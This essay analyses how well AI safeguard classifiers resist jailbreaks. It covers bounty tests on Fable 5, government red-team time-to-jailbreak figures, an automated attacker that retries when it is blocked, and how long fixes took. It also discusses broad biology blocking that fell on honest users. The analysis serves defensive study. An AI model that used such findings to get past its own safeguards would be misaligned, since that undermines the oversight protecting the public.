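Anthropic used classifiers much more widely when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. They covered cybersecurity as well as biology, and a request that triggered one went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, which is per request. A session of 20 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of refusal, has about a 1% chance of at least one refusal.

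Before the launch, bounty participants made about 100,000 jailbreak attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on particular tasks, SC Media reported, citing the model's system card, the developer's description of its tests and risks. Anthropic told ITPro that outside testing organizations also found no universal jailbreak. In a separate test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the classifiers blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

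A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak doesn't confidently rule out an average rate of one every 333 hours. At that rate, participants would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. One person could put in 333 hours in about eight weeks of full-time work, which is well within reach of a criminal group or a hostile government.

The calculation also treats all hours as equal, but the experts who broke the third Constitutional Classifier system showed that many bounty entrants are less skilled than the best attackers.

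### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how much work its experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of dangerous request.

Xander Davies, who leads a team at the Institute that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, gave more detail in a talk that December. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. His team had still broken every system it tested.

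Progress was also uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. UKTN (2025) reported from the Institute's findings that protection also varied between companies. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

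This pattern makes sense for a defender who moves first with limited resources. Like the company in the two-channel game, developers seem to have put most of their effort into biology, where an attack would do the most damage. An attacker with a different aim will face much weaker safeguards.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking advice after about six hours of work.

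Six hours is close to the figures from late 2025, but this doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the model and the kind of misuse were different and the testers' tools were probably better. Expert hours also become a less stable measure as testing is automated, because a team may spend months building a tool and then break each new model in an afternoon. Once such tools are in circulation, the time needed to break a model with them is the more relevant figure for a safeguard that faces real attackers.

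The AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation. It reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. A company that expected embarrassing results could decline to take part, so the Institute's measurements may make the industry look better than it is.

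### Changes to Fable 5 after its release

Fable 5's safeguards changed at least three times in its first two months, and only one of the changes was a response to a bypass.

The first came within about two days. Anthropic had launched the model with a restriction on helping to develop advanced language models, and did not tell users when it applied. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After users protested, Anthropic apologized, made the restriction visible, and warned that people might see more false alarms.

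Developers rarely explain what they gain by keeping a safeguard secret, but Anthropic did. "Invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly," it wrote in a statement quoted in LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. A visible safeguard is easier to get past, so it has to block more requests to be equally effective. This fits the finding by Jain, Hartmann and Li that attackers did much better when they could see the responses to their earlier attempts. An attacker who doesn't know that a safeguard has been triggered can learn little from the attempt. But an honest user may get a worse answer and never find out why. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

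The second change followed the bypass Amazon researchers reported. Accounts differ on whether the repair could have begun sooner. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the government's calls to Anthropic says the company dismissed the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic says the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. Outsiders can't settle this from the public record, so it is hard to say how long the repair itself took.

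When Fable 5 returned in July, some users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that an outside benchmarking firm found the cause within a day. The model was the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The third change loosened a safeguard. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular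 design still go to the weaker model.

Starting strict and loosening later is a sensible way to move first if the defender can revise the safeguard. Early mistakes then fall mostly on honest users, who complain, so the developer can correct them, whereas attackers who benefit from a loose safeguard keep quiet. The drawback was considerable, though, since for two months people with harmless medical questions often got a weaker model.

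Fable 5.1 followed in September with stronger hacking skills, and Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin. The classifiers still caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. The same model is available with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5.1, so comparing the two gives an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

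Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Verified organizations have something to lose if Anthropic catches them misusing the model, which helps deter misuse.

### Reports, severity and missing cases

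A developer can fix only the weaknesses it knows about, and Anthropic learns of them from bounties, government testers and outside researchers. Anthropic had raised its top reward from $15,000 to $35,000 by the later Constitutional Classifier tests. It also gave participants sample questions and marking guides, which improved the reports. After the June incident, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to begin emergency measures immediately for the most serious cases.

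To decide which reports are urgent, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with its industry partners. A jailbreak scores higher if:

- it gives attackers abilities that existing tools don't;
- it works on many kinds of task;
- it takes little effort or skill to turn into an attack;
- it is easy to find or already public.

The total sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0 today.

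The bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably score 0 or close to it, because by Anthropic's account much weaker models could do the same things. The US government evidently judged it differently. A shared scale might prevent such disagreements, but the developer benefits from a low score, and the most important judgement, how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, is open to dispute. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but critical is the top level of the scale, so this finding does not rule out less serious ones.

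Developers also withhold some information on purpose. Sharma and colleagues omitted details of their method to protect the system, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on its redactions. When Fable 5 came out, CyberScoop noticed that the announcement ruled out known universal jailbreaks but did not specify whether testers had found partial ones. Two task-specific jailbreaks were disclosed in the system card, where fewer people would look. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a jailbreak would help people repeat it, but it also means that outsiders mostly see the results a company is comfortable with.

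The largest gap in these records is jailbreaks that succeed unnoticed, which developers can't report because they don't know about them. As a result, a safeguard that misses more attacks can have a better-looking record.

Testers can estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered by comparing independent searches. Suppose two teams each find 10 jailbreaks, and only two are the same. The second team found a fifth of the first team's jailbreaks. If it also found a fifth of all jailbreaks, there are about 50. The teams have found 18 of them, so about 32 remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks, but the public would learn more from it than from a statement that one team found nothing. This would require companies to publish how much their testers' findings overlap.

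### Repair times for filters and for software

Records of ordinary software flaws are more complete, because researchers have long tracked them publicly. They also show what happens when attackers and defenders both find flaws much faster. In 2026 Anthropic ran Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its restricted Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often depend on volunteers.

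By May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that repairs took about two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The number of repairs was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some repairs may have gone unannounced.

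But the backlog of unfixed flaws grew. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. The percentage doesn't measure speed directly, because new reports kept arriving and maintainers had little time to fix the latest ones. VulnCheck also found many discrepancies in the published data, which covered only a small part of what Anthropic says it found. Still, flaws have clearly been found faster than they have been fixed. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described the underlying problem as human processes trying to handle findings that arrive at machine speed.

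Companies that fix their own products have done better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies control the code and pay the people who repair it, but their customers still have to install the patches.

A developer that hosts a classifier avoids even that last step, and it doesn't have to persuade a volunteer that the problem is real. It can also try the new version on live traffic before letting it block anything, and switch back if something goes wrong. Sangfor needed only 16 to 24 hours for each of its updates. Fable 5's changes took longer:

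| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Making a hidden restriction visible | About 2 days after launch |
| Retraining the cybersecurity classifier after Amazon's report | 18 days after the export order |
| Narrowing the biology classifier | 59 days after launch, including several weeks of work |
| Fixing a serious flaw in open-source software | About two weeks on average, with most still unfixed |

On these figures, Anthropic's retraining was no quicker than an average software repair. The comparison is rough, because the 18 days included negotiations with the government and the work was less urgent while the model was offline. The biology change was difficult because a classifier has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that look very similar, whereas a software patch usually has one right behaviour to restore. A developer can block a reported jailbreak quickly by blocking everything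 like it, as the new cybersecurity classifier partly did, but working out which of those requests to allow again takes weeks.

Whether a repair is quick enough depends on how soon attackers can find the next jailbreak. Suppose attackers need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, as the Institute's experts did for some models, and start again as soon as the developer closes the last one. If the developer takes 24 hours to notice and close each jailbreak, the safeguard works for 7 hours out of every 31, or 23% of the time. If the developer takes 18 days, it works less than 2% of the time. With 24-hour repairs, the safeguard would work 90% of the time only if attackers needed 216 hours to find each jailbreak.

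Real attackers don't usually start again immediately, and each repair should make the next jailbreak harder to find. But a careful attacker may go unnoticed for much longer than a day. Developers could replace these guesses with measurements by having the same experts attack a classifier again after each repair and publishing how long each attack took.
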